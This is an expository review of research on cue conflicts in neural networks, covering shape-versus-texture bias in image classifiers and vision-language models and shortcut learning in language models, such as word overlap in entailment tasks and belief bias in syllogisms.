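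Degrading the training images didn't help either. Classifiers trained on degraded images whose texture always matched the object got only 5.6% of the conflict images right. This seems to contradict *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision* (Lu, Thorat and colleagues, 2025), which trained networks on images that began as a newborn might see them and gradually improved to adult vision. One version of this training raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 34% to 90%. A milder version raised it to 70% and made the network slightly more accurate than one trained the ordinary way (65.0% compared with 63.0%).

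The likely explanation is that the two procedures remove different information. Lu and colleagues separately tested simulations of sharpness, colour and sensitivity to contrast. Simulating contrast sensitivity alone gave a shape bias of 73%, but blur alone gave only 41%. Newborns can't see faint differences between light and dark, which in photographs carry much of the texture but little of the overall shape. Degrading an image should therefore reduce reliance on texture only if it makes texture less informative.

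### Later classifiers

The networks of 2018 are a poor guide to current ones. Among the 52 models that Geirhos and colleagues compared in 2021, vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and relate them through an operation called attention, had a higher shape bias than most convolutional networks. *Are Convolutional Neural Networks or Transformers more like human vision?* (2021) reports the same difference, but also that a convolutional network's errors were more like people's overall. Attention may not be the cause of the higher shape bias. When Hermann and colleagues replaced convolution with attention in a ResNet-50 and kept the training the same, shape bias fell from 23.2% to 20.2%.

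*Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (2023) reports a shape bias of 87%, a record at the time, for a transformer trained on about 4 billion images. The model kept its preference for shape after a final round of training on ImageNet. Both its size and its amount of training data were exceptional, so the score doesn't show which was responsible. Image generators used as classifiers have scored higher, and Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024), in *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, describe them as the only models known to reach the human level.

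Training with language also seems to increase shape bias. *ConvNet vs Transformer, Supervised vs CLIP* (2023) found a higher shape bias in CLIP models, which are trained to match images with their captions, than in comparable models trained on labels, with a maximum of 46.4%. *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* (2024) found that larger CLIP models don't always have a higher shape bias. It also found that ordinary fine-tuning on ImageNet weakens the bias, while fine-tuning that still matches images with text preserves it. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports a marked shift towards shape when language guides the training of an ordinary classifier.

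Most networks still choose the shape much less often than people do. *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently* describes new conflict images made from 3D models. When the outline was the only cue to shape, five top-performing networks chose the shape category on 35% of trials and the texture category on 27%, a shape bias of about 56%. People asked for the shape got it right on 87% of trials.

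### Changing the preference with a prompt

Unlike a classifier with a fixed list of categories, a vision-language model also takes instructions. Gavrikov and colleagues showed the style-transfer images to various vision-language models and asked which of 16 options best described each image. Shape bias ranged from 52.9% to 73.8%. Most of the models had a higher shape bias than the CLIP network that many of them use to process images, which scored roughly 60%.

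They then explicitly asked the models for the shape or the texture, and used a language model to search for more effective wording. Across these prompts, shape bias ranged from 49% to 72%, while the share of answers that matched either cue changed little. The search used the same images as the final test, so the results show that such prompts exist, but not that they would work on new images. Steering towards texture usually worked better than steering towards shape, perhaps because the models already favoured shape.

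People are similar in this respect. In the original experiments, ten participants told to ignore texture answered almost exactly like those with neutral instructions. Ten others told to ignore shape still had a shape bias of about 70%.

Gavrikov and colleagues could also see the probability that a few of the models gave each option. These models usually put almost all of the probability on a single answer. In one of them, the shape and texture categories were the two most likely options for only 17.7% of the images. A shape bias of 60% in such a model therefore means that it puts nearly all of the probability on the shape in some images and on the texture in others, not that it is 60% confident in the shape of each object.

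These models are now several generations old. In *Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting*, Gavrikov, Uselis and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on seven other cue conflicts and collected ten human answers for each image. One of these conflicts, which combines the coarse pattern of one object with the fine detail of another, is fairly close to shape against texture. The table gives the range across four models. The last two columns show how often the models chose a cue when prompted to.

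| First cue against second | People choosing first | Models choosing first | First, when asked | Second, when asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left against right | 51% | 47–72% | 100% | 100% |
| Object against a word written over it | 68% | 57–93% | 97–99% | 99–100% |
| Foreground against background | 60% | 52–55% | 55–76% | 54–68% |
| Coarse pattern against fine detail | 80% | 42–60% | 57–68% | 48–67% |

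The search for prompts used different object categories from the final test, so the prompts that worked should also work on new images. Gemma-4-12B chose the written word for 6.6% of the images with a neutral prompt and for 98.7% when prompted for the text. The neutral result is therefore evidence of the model's default behavior, but almost no evidence of what it can do.

Prompts seem to fail when the language part of the model doesn't receive the cue in a usable form. Probes could identify the objects on the left and right, or the object and the word, with 96 to 99% accuracy, but reached at most 72% for coarse and fine patterns. The researchers trained a few extra inputs to the image-processing part of two models, leaving the models unchanged. With these inputs, the models chose the desired cue on 87 to 99% of the images in the last two rows of the table. The information was in the image,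 but using it required access to the model's internals.

Giving the models five worked examples instead of an instruction rarely had the intended effect. When the answer in every example was the written word, this rule appeared in 74 to 100% of the models' explanations, but the models chose the word for only 3 to 35% of the images. A model's description of the rule was therefore poor evidence of the cue it would follow.

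## Preference, reliance and sensitivity in the texture dispute

Many researchers took the style-transfer results as evidence that convolutional networks recognise ordinary objects by texture. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) tested this by weakening one cue at a time in ordinary photographs. A standard ResNet-50 lost far more accuracy when shape was weakened than when texture was. Part of the disagreement comes from using one score, shape bias, to answer three different questions.

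### Three quantities

A hypothetical network shows how much preference, reliance and sensitivity can differ. It adds up the evidence for each category and picks the category with the most, provided that total is above 1. An object's shape always contributes 2 units of evidence, and its texture 3.

| Quantity | Test | Result for this network |
|---|---|---|
| Preference | Shape and texture point to different categories | Texture wins every time, by 3 to 2 |
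| Reliance | The tester removes one cue from an ordinary image | No loss, because either cue alone exceeds 1 |
| Sensitivity | The image contains only one cue | 100% correct with either cue |

This network has a shape bias of 0%, yet it would still recognise every object if texture were removed. If we raise the threshold from 1 to 2.5, its preference stays the same, but it fails whenever texture is missing.

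If an image contains only two cues, shape and texture, removing texture leaves only shape, so a model's reliance on texture depends on its sensitivity to shape. Real photographs also contain colour and background, so suppression tests and single-cue tests can give different results.

The distinction alone doesn't settle the dispute. In this simple model, losing the cue that wins a conflict always does at least as much harm as losing the other cue. A network that follows texture in conflicts but is harmed more by losing shape doesn't fit the model. Averaging over varied images can produce this pattern, but so can a difference in cue strength between the two sets of images.

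### From winning a conflict to reliance

The argument from the style-transfer images to reliance on texture needs five premises, and critics have objected to each.

1. The images combine the shape of one category with only the texture of another. Burgert and colleagues object that the texture also brings colour and pieces of shape with it.
2. The two cues are equally strong. But the texture covers the background as well as the object.
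3. The shape-bias score is a fair summary of the network's answers. But it ignores many of the answers, and it depends on which labels the tester allows.
4. People and networks did the same task. But people chose from icons that showed the shapes of objects.
5. The cue that wins a conflict is the one that matters most in ordinary photographs. Burgert and colleagues object that a cue may win because it is more conspicuous, not because the network normally depends on it.

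Better images and a better score could repair the first four. The fifth would still need separate evidence.

### What the style-transfer images contain

In one image, an algorithm has applied the texture of a chair to the outline of a boat. Burgert and colleagues point out that recognisable contours of the chair remain, so a network that answers "chair" may have used the chair's shape. Some of the original texture pictures showed many bottles side by side, which makes this problem hard to avoid.

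In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues looked for such leaks by comparing how well networks recognised each category in the style-transfer images with how well they did on silhouettes and edges. If the texture cue were pure, accuracy on it should be unrelated to accuracy on silhouettes and edges, but they found some correlation. Accuracy on the shape cue correlated with accuracy on edges but not on silhouettes, which suggests that the cue conveys local contours better than the overall outline.

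They also asked 22 people to name both the shape and the texture in the style-transfer images. People named the shape correctly 78% of the time and the texture only 42%. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa (1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance), was 0.73 for shape and 0.29 for texture. On the researchers' own single-cue images, 66 people were right 99% of the time about shape and 87% about texture, with kappas of 0.98 and 0.80. The comparison somewhat favours the single-cue images, because each required only one judgement, but 42% is still low for a cue that is supposed to be as recognisable as shape.

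### Signal strength

People had trouble naming the textures, but networks seem to have the opposite imbalance. In *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers*, Wolff and Wolff (2022) edited the style-transfer images without changing the trained ResNet-50 that classified them. They removed the texture outside the object, then made the object smaller. The last two columns of the table below are calculated from their figures for shape bias and for the share of images that the network classified by either cue.

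| Version of the images | Shape bias | Shape answers | Texture answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 21.4% | 14% | 52% |
| Landscape as background | 55.2% | 32% | 26% |
| White background | 66.3% | 44% | 22% |
| White background, object at 50% size | 87.7% | 50% | 7% |
| White background, object at 25% size | 89.1% | 38% | 5% |

The same network can therefore appear strongly biased towards either texture or shape. A white background not only weakens texture but also strengthens shape, because it makes the outline stand out. The landscape background helps check for this effect, and with it the network still chose shape slightly more often than texture.

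Wolff and Wolff use geometry to explain the effect of size. Texture covers an object's area, while the outline follows only its perimeter, so halving the object's width and height leaves a quarter of the texture but half of the outline. This doubles the ratio of outline to texture.

They also trained networks from scratch on images that each contained two simple features, such as a plus sign and a blue circle, then tested them on conflict images that paired features from different categories. The networks preferred features that covered more pixels, whether these were shapes, textures or colours. Swapping the sizes of the largest and smallest features reversed the preferences. Preference for a feature fell when its colour varied, when it resembled another category's feature, or when it was missing from some of the training images. The researchers summarise this as signal minus noise. This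 description is helpful, but it is not yet a formula for predicting preferences because it has no common unit for the different kinds of noise. It is also unclear how to count the pixels of a cat's shape.

Tartaglini, Vong and Lake (2022), in *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines*, got a similar result with a method based on experiments with children. They took an image, a second image with the same shape and a third with the same texture, and measured whether the network's internal values for the first image were closer to those for the second or the third. Every comparison counts toward the score, but the method needs more than black-box access. As they faded the background texture to white, ResNet-50's share of shape choices rose from 2% to slightly above half, and vision transformers reached 70 to 80%.

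An untrained ResNet-50 also chose shape fairly often in this test. Tartaglini and colleagues suspected that this was because the matching shapes overlapped pixel for pixel, so they moved the objects to random positions. All the models still chose shape more than half the time. With unfamiliar shapes and textures, they chose shape less often, and some preferred texture when the objects were large. Removing the background therefore weakens the evidence for a texture bias but doesn't establish a general preference for shape.

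These results seem to conflict with earlier tests in which networks favoured texture even when it only filled a silhouette. Both teams explain the difference by noting that filling a silhouette erases the contours inside an object, such as a cat's eyes, while style transfer keeps many of them. Whether a network "prefers shape" therefore depends partly on whether shape includes these local details or only the outline.

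### The ratio and the label set

Shape bias is a ratio, so it doesn't measure how many images the network recognised. Kim and colleagues give the example of a model that picks the shape category for 8% of the images and the texture category for 2%. Its shape bias is 80%, the same as that of a model that picks shape for 80% and texture for 20%. Similarly, when Wolff and Wolff shrank the objects from 50% to 25% of their original size, shape bias rose slightly, but the share of images in which the network recognised the shape fell from 50% to 38%.

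The score also depends on which labels the tester allows. An ImageNet classifier chooses among 1,000 categories, but the test converts its answers to a list of 16. If a network's first guess for an image with a cat's shape is "rabbit" and its second is "cat", the test counts the answer as "cat" because "rabbit" is not on the list. The network then gets credit for a shape that was only its second guess.

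The effect of restricting the label set varies between networks. In Kim and colleagues' results, an ordinary ResNet-50 has a shape bias of 18% with all the labels and 22% with the restricted set, so the restriction can't explain its preference for texture. A ResNet-50 with strong adversarial training scores 90% with all the labels and 74% with the restricted set. Because the restriction can raise or lower the score, it could change the ranking of networks with similar scores.

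### The icons

Tartaglini and colleagues suggested in 2022 that people may have noticed both the cat shape and the elephant texture, and that the answer icons then encouraged them to answer by shape. Burgert and colleagues make the same objection. In their own experiment, people chose from an alphabetical list of written category names instead of icons, but none of the images had conflicting shape and texture, so the experiment didn't test whether the icons had changed anyone's answers.

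A better explanation may be that the textures were hard to recognise. Icons could hardly explain why even participants told to ignore shape mostly relied on it, but people who couldn't recognise the texture would have had little choice but to use shape. Part of the difference between people and networks may then come from what each can recognise in these images, rather than from what they prefer when both cues are clear.

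### Removing one cue at a time

To measure reliance, Burgert and colleagues used 800 photographs, 50 for each of 16 categories, mostly ones that a ResNet-50 classified with high confidence. They made four altered versions of each:

- To suppress global shape, they cut the image into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffled the pieces.
- To suppress local shape, they did the same with a 6 × 6 grid.
- To suppress texture, they applied a filter that smooths surfaces but mostly keeps edges.
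- To suppress colour, they converted the image to greyscale.

Twenty people took part. Each saw only one version of any photograph, for 200 milliseconds, followed by a noise mask. The networks classified the same images, and an answer counted as correct only if the network gave the right category a probability above 50%. The table shows the remaining accuracy as a share of accuracy on the original photographs.

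| | Without global shape | Without local shape | Without texture | Without colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 95% | 65% | 93% | 97% |
| MobileNetV3 | 80% | 22% | 76% | 86% |
| CLIP (vision transformer) | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

The standard ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy without texture but only 28% without local shape. When the network's top guess counted as its answer regardless of probability, the figures were 84% and 36%. The network lost more accuracy without local shape than without texture in 88% of ImageNet's 1,000 categories. The exceptions included zebras, corn and stone walls.

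A modern training recipe greatly raised the same network's accuracy on images without local shape, to 62%. Networks trained on aerial photographs relied much more on texture, which makes sense for categories such as fields and residential areas.

Shuffling removes shape, but it also adds straight edges where the pieces meet. Burgert and colleagues tested the effect of these edges alone by drawing them over intact photographs. With an 8 × 8 grid, the standard ResNet-50 scored 54% when only the edges were added and 7% when the pieces were shuffled. The edges therefore account for a good part of its loss, although shuffling is much more harmful than the edges alone. For ConvNeXtV2, the scores were 91% and 35%, so the edges explain little of its loss.

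The unequal strength of the suppression is a bigger problem. By the researchers' measures, a smoothing filter nearly identical to the one used left 52% of the texture, while shuffling a 6 × 6 grid left 18% of the shape. A network could lose more accuracy from the shuffling simply because shuffling removes more shape than smoothing removes texture. The results are good evidence that ResNet-50 can recognise these photographs with much less texture, but weak evidence that it depends more on shape than on texture.

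### Equal damage

Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, try to make the comparison fairer. They point out that measures of remaining shape are misleading, because moving a picture by five pixels lowers them sharply without making the object harder to recognise. The relevant quantity is how much information about the category each alteration destroys.

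They describe every image with a fixed set of features that capture its patterns at different scales and positions. From the original images, they work out a way of combining these features that separates the categories. The separability *J* is the scatter between the categories divided by the scatter within them, and the damage done by an alteration is

damage = 1 − *J*(altered images) / *J*(original images)

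If an alteration reduces *J* from 4 to 3, the damage is 0.25. The researchers then compared blurring, which removes texture, with smooth warping, which distorts shape. At similar levels of damage, all five of their convolutional networks kept less accuracy under blurring than under warping, so the researchers concluded that these networks rely more on texture. Burgert and colleagues found the opposite.

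Matching the damage is an improvement, but it may not explain the reversal. Jiang and colleagues also replaced shuffling with warping, which moves the parts of an object around without cutting through them. A network that recognises objects by local shape might cope well with warping but badly with shuffling. Blur also weakens edges, so it doesn't test texture alone. The measure of damage, in turn, depends on the features it uses. The researchers fitted up to 512 components to only 800 images, so some of the separation between categories may reflect quirks of those photographs.

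### One cue at a time

Kim and colleagues took a third approach and measured sensitivity. Their benchmark, REFINED-BIAS, has 6,000 images from 20 categories. Ten of the categories, such as hourglass and clock, are easy to recognise by shape, and the other ten, such as strawberry and cheetah, by texture. A shape image shows white contours on black. A texture image shows rearranged patches from inside the object, without its outline.

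The score uses the position of the correct category in the network's full list of 1,000 guesses. If the correct category for image *i* is in position *r*ᵢ, the sensitivity over *N* images is

sensitivity = (1/*N*) × (1/*r*₁ + 1/*r*₂ + … + 1/*r*ₙ)

The right answer scores 1 if the network ranks it first, 0.5 if second and 0.01 if hundredth. Ordinary accuracy would score the last two as 0. However, networks that behave differently can get similar scores. A network that always ranks the right answer second scores 0.5, and one that ranks it first half the time and far down the list otherwise scores about the same.

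The table compares four versions of ResNet-50. Shape bias comes from the old images with the restricted labels, and the sensitivities come from REFINED-BIAS.

| Training | Shape bias | Shape sensitivity | Texture sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 22% | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| Modern recipe with mixed images | 21% | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| ImageNet and Stylized-ImageNet | 37% | 0.73 | 0.51 |
| Strong adversarial training | 74% | 0.43 | 0.50 |

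The adversarially trained network is worse than the standard one at recognising objects from their contours, even though adversarial training seems to be the best way to make a network use shape when judged on the old images. Its shape bias may have risen because it makes even less use of texture, at least in the style-transfer images. The modern recipe, by contrast, gives the lowest shape bias and the highest sensitivity to shape. On the new benchmark, the 12 adversarially trained networks showed no significant overall change in preference.

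Kim and colleagues' argument that their benchmark is more reliable is partly circular. They decided in advance that adversarial training should favour neither cue, then counted agreement with this expectation as a success, even though such training could plausibly change which cue a network follows. Their conclusion also depends on the categories used. When they repeated the analysis with categories that have no distinctive shape or texture, adversarial training had a significant effect on preference, while the methods they expected to favour shape did not. They treat this as a reason to use only distinctive categories, but it is also a reason not to assume that the results apply to other categories.

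### Do single-cue tests still measure preference?

Kim and colleagues say that they do, and more precisely than before. They define shape preference as

shape sensitivity / (shape sensitivity + texture sensitivity)

The made-up network at the start of this section has a sensitivity of 1 to both shape and texture, so the formula would give it a shape preference of 50%, even though it follows texture in every conflict. The formula can't detect this because no image in the benchmark makes the two cues compete. The formula also compares recognition of different objects, such as an hourglass by its outline and a strawberry by its surface.

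Trained networks also behave differently when a competing cue is present. Park and colleagues' classifiers, for example, recognised far more objects without an added texture than with a conflicting one. Single-cue scores help to explain a preference, since a network can't follow a cue it can't recognise. But the ratio compares sensitivities, and a tester still needs conflict images to find out which cue a network follows.

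### Object anagrams

Sensitivity to contours differs from sensitivity to the arrangement of an object's parts. Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) tested sensitivity to arrangement in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, using pairs of pictures made from the same 16 square pieces. For example, the pieces form a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in another. The two pictures have the same local texture, so a network must use the arrangement to tell them apart.

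A network gets a point only if it recognises both pictures. With nine categories, random guessing would succeed on 1/9 × 1/9 of the pairs, or about 1.2%. A network that answered "wolf" to everything would get no point for this pair, since it would be wrong about the elephant.

ResNet-50 scored 16.7%. Networks that can use only small patches scored between 1.4 and 5.5%, so clues at the seams between the pieces are probably not enough to solve the task. Of two transformers with the same size and similar ImageNet accuracy, the one trained on labels scored 23.6%, and SigLIP, trained on images with text, scored 77.8%.

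Across 86 networks, the correlation between this score and shape bias was 0.64, so each explains about 41% of the variance in the other. Stylized images, adversarial training and a method that keeps only the most active units in each layer all raised shape bias a lot but changed the anagram score little or not at all. The result for adversarial training agrees with the results on REFINED-BIAS, but the result for stylized images doesn't, since the network trained on them was better at recognising contours on REFINED-BIAS. That network may have learned to use local contours without learning how they fit together.

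The anagram score also correlated more strongly than shape bias with performance under noise (0.81 versus 0.62) and with using the object rather than the background (0.76 versus 0.32). Doshi and colleagues argue that models should be good at both shape and texture, and that setting one against the other obscures this. Their score is a good measure of how well a network uses shape, but it can't show which cue the network will follow when shape and texture conflict.

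### The case for texture

*Position: Evidence and Implications of Texture Bias in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning, defends the original conclusion. It argues that apparent evidence for shape usually reflects local fragments, and that networks still put texture ahead of global shape. In the paper's slides, *CNNs Don’t See Shape*, Kayyam (2026) criticises both earlier methods because texture spills into the background in the style-transfer images and the suppression tests leave some of each cue in place.

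The paper's experiment therefore uses very simple images of 28 × 28 pixels. During training, squares always have stripes and circles always have dots, so either shape or texture is enough to solve the task. The objects vary in size and position. The experiment trains networks from scratch on 5,000 images, then tests them under four conditions: both cues together, swapped textures, texture only and shape only.

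The networks were almost always right when images had both cues intact, and they followed texture when images had swapped textures. They also did better with texture alone than with shape alone, so in this experiment they both preferred texture and were more sensitive to it. The texture in the conflict images stays inside the object, which answers the objection that networks follow texture only when it covers the background.

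This result doesn't show that the two cues were equally strong. In an image this small, a square and a circle differ mainly at their corners, while stripes and dots differ across the whole object. The texture-only images make the comparison even less equal because the texture fills the entire picture. Wolff and Wolff's experiments suggest that larger or more distinctive shapes could have reversed the result.

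Kayyam also concludes that the bias comes from the design of convolutional networks and will remain until developers change that design, but a vision transformer and a network with no built-in assumptions about space also did better with texture alone in the same experiment. Convolution therefore can't be the whole explanation, and the images themselves may be responsible. One variant in which only some units stay active relied less on texture, which shows that design has some influence. The advantage disappeared on images of textured digits and clothing.

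### What each side has established

Defenders of the texture claim have good evidence that standard ImageNet networks prefer texture when there is plenty of it, in images where people mostly follow shape. They also have support for a narrower claim about global shape, since a standard ResNet-50 recognises both pictures in only one anagram pair out of six. Burgert and colleagues' results are compatible with this, because the shape information their network needed was mostly local.

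The critics have shown that a network's shape bias depends on the images used to test it. The same ResNet-50 scores 21% on the original images and 66% when the background is white. The critics have also shown that training can raise the score without making a network better at recognising shapes.

Neither side has settled which cue matters more in ordinary photographs. The two suppression studies disagree, and the answer seems to depend on how a tester removes each cue and decides that the removals do equal damage. The evidence on causes is clearer. Changes in training alone more than doubled the accuracy that ResNet-50 kept without local shape, so its dependence on that cue does not come only from its architecture.

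## Surface form against meaning in language models

The texture dispute was partly about whether the images contained only the intended cues. This is harder to ensure in text, because nobody can combine one sentence's meaning with another's wording. Experimenters instead look for a rule that uses only the wording, such as which words appear or their order, and write items for which the rule and the meaning give different answers.

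Subject-verb agreement is a simple case. After "the keys to the cabinet", the verb should be plural because the subject is "keys", but the nearest noun, "cabinet", is singular. Matching the verb to the nearest noun usually works, since in short sentences that noun is normally the subject. People sometimes write "is" after this phrase, an error that psycholinguists call agreement attraction. Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg tested neural networks on agreement in 2016, and in 2019 Goldberg reported strong results for BERT, a language model from Google. BERT could apparently tell a subject from other nouns, but it did not apply this ability in another task.

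### Word overlap and entailment

Natural language inference is the task of deciding whether one sentence, the premise, entails another, the hypothesis. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) suspected that models answer "entailment" whenever all the words of the hypothesis appear in the premise. In MNLI, a standard training set of 392,702 sentence pairs, 2,158 pairs support this rule and 261 contradict it, so word overlap has a validity of 89%.

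The HANS test set includes items that a word-overlap rule gets wrong. The rule answers "entailment" whenever the premise contains every word of the hypothesis, which is incorrect for half of the items. For example, "The actor paid the judge" follows from "The judge was paid by the actor", but not from "The actor was paid by the judge". Both premises contain the same words, so the rule answers "entailment" for both. After training on MNLI, BERT got 100% of the passive items right when the hypothesis followed and 0% when it didn't.

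HANS also tests two narrower rules. Under the subsequence rule, a premise entails any unbroken run of its words, so "The doctor near the actor danced" would entail "The actor danced." Under the constituent rule, a premise entails any complete clause within it, so "If the artist slept, the actor ran" would entail "The artist slept." HANS has 10,000 items for each rule, and in half of them the hypothesis does follow from the premise.

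| | Hypothesis follows | Hypothesis doesn't follow |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, word overlap | 95% | 16% |
| BERT, subsequence | 99% | 4% |
| BERT, constituent | 98% | 16% |
| BERT, all three | 97% | 12% |
| People, all three | 75% | 77% |

BERT scored 84% on MNLI's own test data, but its shortcut gap is 85 points. The bound used for the depth questions shows that BERT followed these rules, or something correlated with them, on at least 76% of the items where the rules give the wrong answer.

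The 95 people whose answers McCoy and colleagues kept found HANS hard, but they made about as many errors on one half as on the other, so difficulty alone doesn't produce a gap like BERT's. One weakness of the design is that all three rules give the answer "entailment" on every HANS item. A model that always answered "entailment" would therefore have a gap of 100 points without comparing any words. BERT's score on MNLI shows that it didn't default to that answer on ordinary sentences, but it might have done so on the short, artificial sentences in HANS.

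Adding 30,000 HANS-like examples to the training data raised BERT's score on HANS to 100%, but BERT had not necessarily learned to reason about meaning. Some passive sentences entail their hypothesis and others don't. When the researchers left out either kind and kept the other, BERT scored 0% on the missing kind. It had probably learned to give all passive sentences the same answer, which is another shortcut.

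Small models still do badly. *UNMASK* (2026), which presents a method for finding shortcuts in text classifiers, reports that an ordinarily trained BERT scored 52.4% on HANS and 9.5% on the word-overlap items whose hypothesis doesn't follow. Training against the shortcuts the method found raised the second score to 54.3%, with wide variation between runs. In *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026), Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model from 2025, scored 52.3% overall, but the model could have got that score either by following the overlap or by guessing. *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (2026) avoids this problem by reporting separate scores for items whose hypothesis follows and items whose hypothesis doesn't.

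*Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (2024) tested large language models on several inference shortcuts and found that the models still used these shortcuts when the prompt included a few worked examples.

### Two rules that fit the same examples

MNLI contained some evidence against the overlap rule, so BERT may have failed because it didn't learn from that evidence or because there was too little of it. A cleaner design uses training examples that fit two rules equally well and test examples on which the rules give different answers, as in the star-and-moon experiment.

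Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Which Features Matter*, built 20 tasks of this kind, called the Mixed Signals Generalization Set. Each pairs one of four linguistic features with one of five surface features. This is a simplified version of one task:

| Use | Sentence | Main verb in "-ing" form? | Contains "the"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training, label 1 | Cats who eat the mice are purring. | Yes | Yes |
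| Training, label 0 | Cats who are eating mice purr. | No | No |
| Test | Cats who eat mice are purring. | Yes | No |
| Test | Cats who are eating the mice purr. | No | Yes |

A model that answers 1 and then 0 on the test sentences has learned the linguistic rule about the main verb, while one that answers 0 and then 1 has learned to look for "the". The score is the correlation between the model's answers and the answers the linguistic rule gives, from −1 to 1. If a model follows the linguistic rule on a share *a* of each kind of test sentence, its score is 2*a* − 1. For example, a model that follows it on 80% of each kind scores 0.6.

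Warstadt and colleagues trained 12 versions of RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT, on between 1 million and 1 billion words of ordinary text, and compared them with the public version, which was trained on about 30 billion. Before comparing them, they tested whether each model could learn each feature by training it on that feature alone, and left out results for any feature it couldn't learn.

Most of the models could learn both kinds of feature, but the 12 versions trained on less data usually followed the surface rule. Only the public version regularly followed the linguistic rule, and it still followed the surface rule much of the time. The researchers then replaced a few training examples with ones that fit only the linguistic rule. The models trained on 1 billion words switched to that rule when these examples made up between 0.1% and 0.3% of the data. Those trained on 10 or 100 million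 words needed between 0.3% and 1%, and those trained on 1 million never fully switched.

The researchers conclude that models learn to detect a linguistic feature long before they learn to prefer it. The amount of training text may not be the only cause, because the models trained on less text were also smaller and the publicly released model had read more varied sources. Models rarely relied on sentence length but often relied on title case, so a single score for "surface bias" would hide large differences between surface features.

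Language models can also pick up a rule from examples in a prompt, without further training. In *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023) prompted two versions of GPT-3 with 16 labelled examples that fit two rules. In one task, the examples labelled 1 were positive film reviews and those labelled 0 were negative restaurant reviews. The model's label for a positive restaurant review then shows whether it sorts by sentiment or topic. In tests from January 2023, both versions showed a strong bias towards sentiment.

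The examples were pairs of sentences from MNLI that fit both entailment and word overlap. The original model, davinci, followed overlap on 69.5% of the items that separated the two rules, while text-davinci-002, the version trained to follow instructions, did so on 39.2%. Si and colleagues suggest that instruction training had exposed text-davinci-002 to similar tasks. If so, its preference for entailment may come from recognising the task rather than from a general tendency to go by meaning.

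Neither rule is wrong in such a test, because a user could want to sort sentences by overlap. The researchers therefore tried to make the models follow the overlap rule. Telling text-davinci-002 to go by overlap lowered its use of overlap by 3.8 percentage points. Even when half of the examples fit only the overlap rule, it followed that rule on 51.9% of the items. Steering it towards the type of text was much easier. When the labels named the two types, government documents and fiction, instead of being 0 and 1, its use of that distinction rose from 28.7% to 95.5%. A preference measured with one prompt may therefore be easy or very hard to change, depending on the cue.

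### Belief against logic

A conclusion can be believable without following from the premises. Suppose all students read and some readers are professors. It doesn't follow that some students are professors, since the professors may all be readers who aren't students. If we replace "are professors" with "write essays", the argument has the same form and is still invalid, but people are much more likely to accept it. In a 1983 experiment by Evans and colleagues, people accepted invalid arguments with believable conclusions about 90% of the time.

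A reasoner's own beliefs can act as a cue, both when a passage contradicts something a model learned in training and when an argument's validity conflicts with its believability. In *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks*, Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2024) wrote new arguments that varied validity and believability independently. They gave the same arguments to people and to five language models from 2022 and 2023: Chinchilla, three versions of PaLM 2, and GPT-3.5. They also included arguments made of nonsense words, for which prior beliefs could not suggest an answer.

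People and all five models were more accurate when valid arguments had believable conclusions and invalid arguments had unbelievable ones. The main error for both people and models was calling an argument valid because its conclusion was believable. GPT-3.5 and the two larger versions of PaLM 2 still recognised most valid arguments, while Chinchilla and the medium-sized PaLM 2 answered mostly by believability. The models also tended to struggle with the same arguments as people, even among arguments with the same combination of validity and believability.

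The models resembled people only in part. When the arguments used nonsense words, GPT-3.5 and Chinchilla tended to call all of them valid, while people had only a slight bias toward that answer. Lampinen and colleagues corrected the models' log-probabilities for how likely each answer was in general. Without this correction, several models called every argument valid. The other models still showed the belief effect, so the correction probably didn't create it. But someone who saw only the answers, not the log-probabilities, might have missed the effect in the models that called everything valid.

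An easier task shows that belief can influence models without significantly affecting their accuracy. Given the premise that puddles are bigger than seas, people and models nearly always concluded that seas are smaller than puddles, and belief had no significant effect on the accuracy of either. But the models were less confident when the right answer contradicted belief. In terms of cue combination, belief still had some weight, but the evidence from logic outweighed it.

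Two papers from 2025 seem to disagree about newer models. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* finds that current models are better at judging formal validity than plausibility, while people show the opposite pattern. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* argues from models' internal activations that they confuse the two. Both could be right, because a model can judge validity accurately overall and still make most of its errors on arguments whose validity conflicts with the plausibility of their conclusions.

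A 2026 competition scored systems on both accuracy and the influence of belief. As *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026) describes it, the task has 960 arguments, balanced across the four combinations of validity and believability, and the score is

accuracy / (1 + ln(1 + content effect))

where the content effect measures how much believability changes the answers. A system that called everything valid would have no content effect, but its accuracy would be only 50%, so the formula doesn't reward a constant answer.

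### Sentence patterns and subject areas

A model may also learn to associate certain sentence patterns with certain topics. Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, give the example of a model that answers "France" to both "Where is Paris located?" and "Quickly sit Paris clouded?". The second question is meaningless but has the same sequence of parts of speech as the first.

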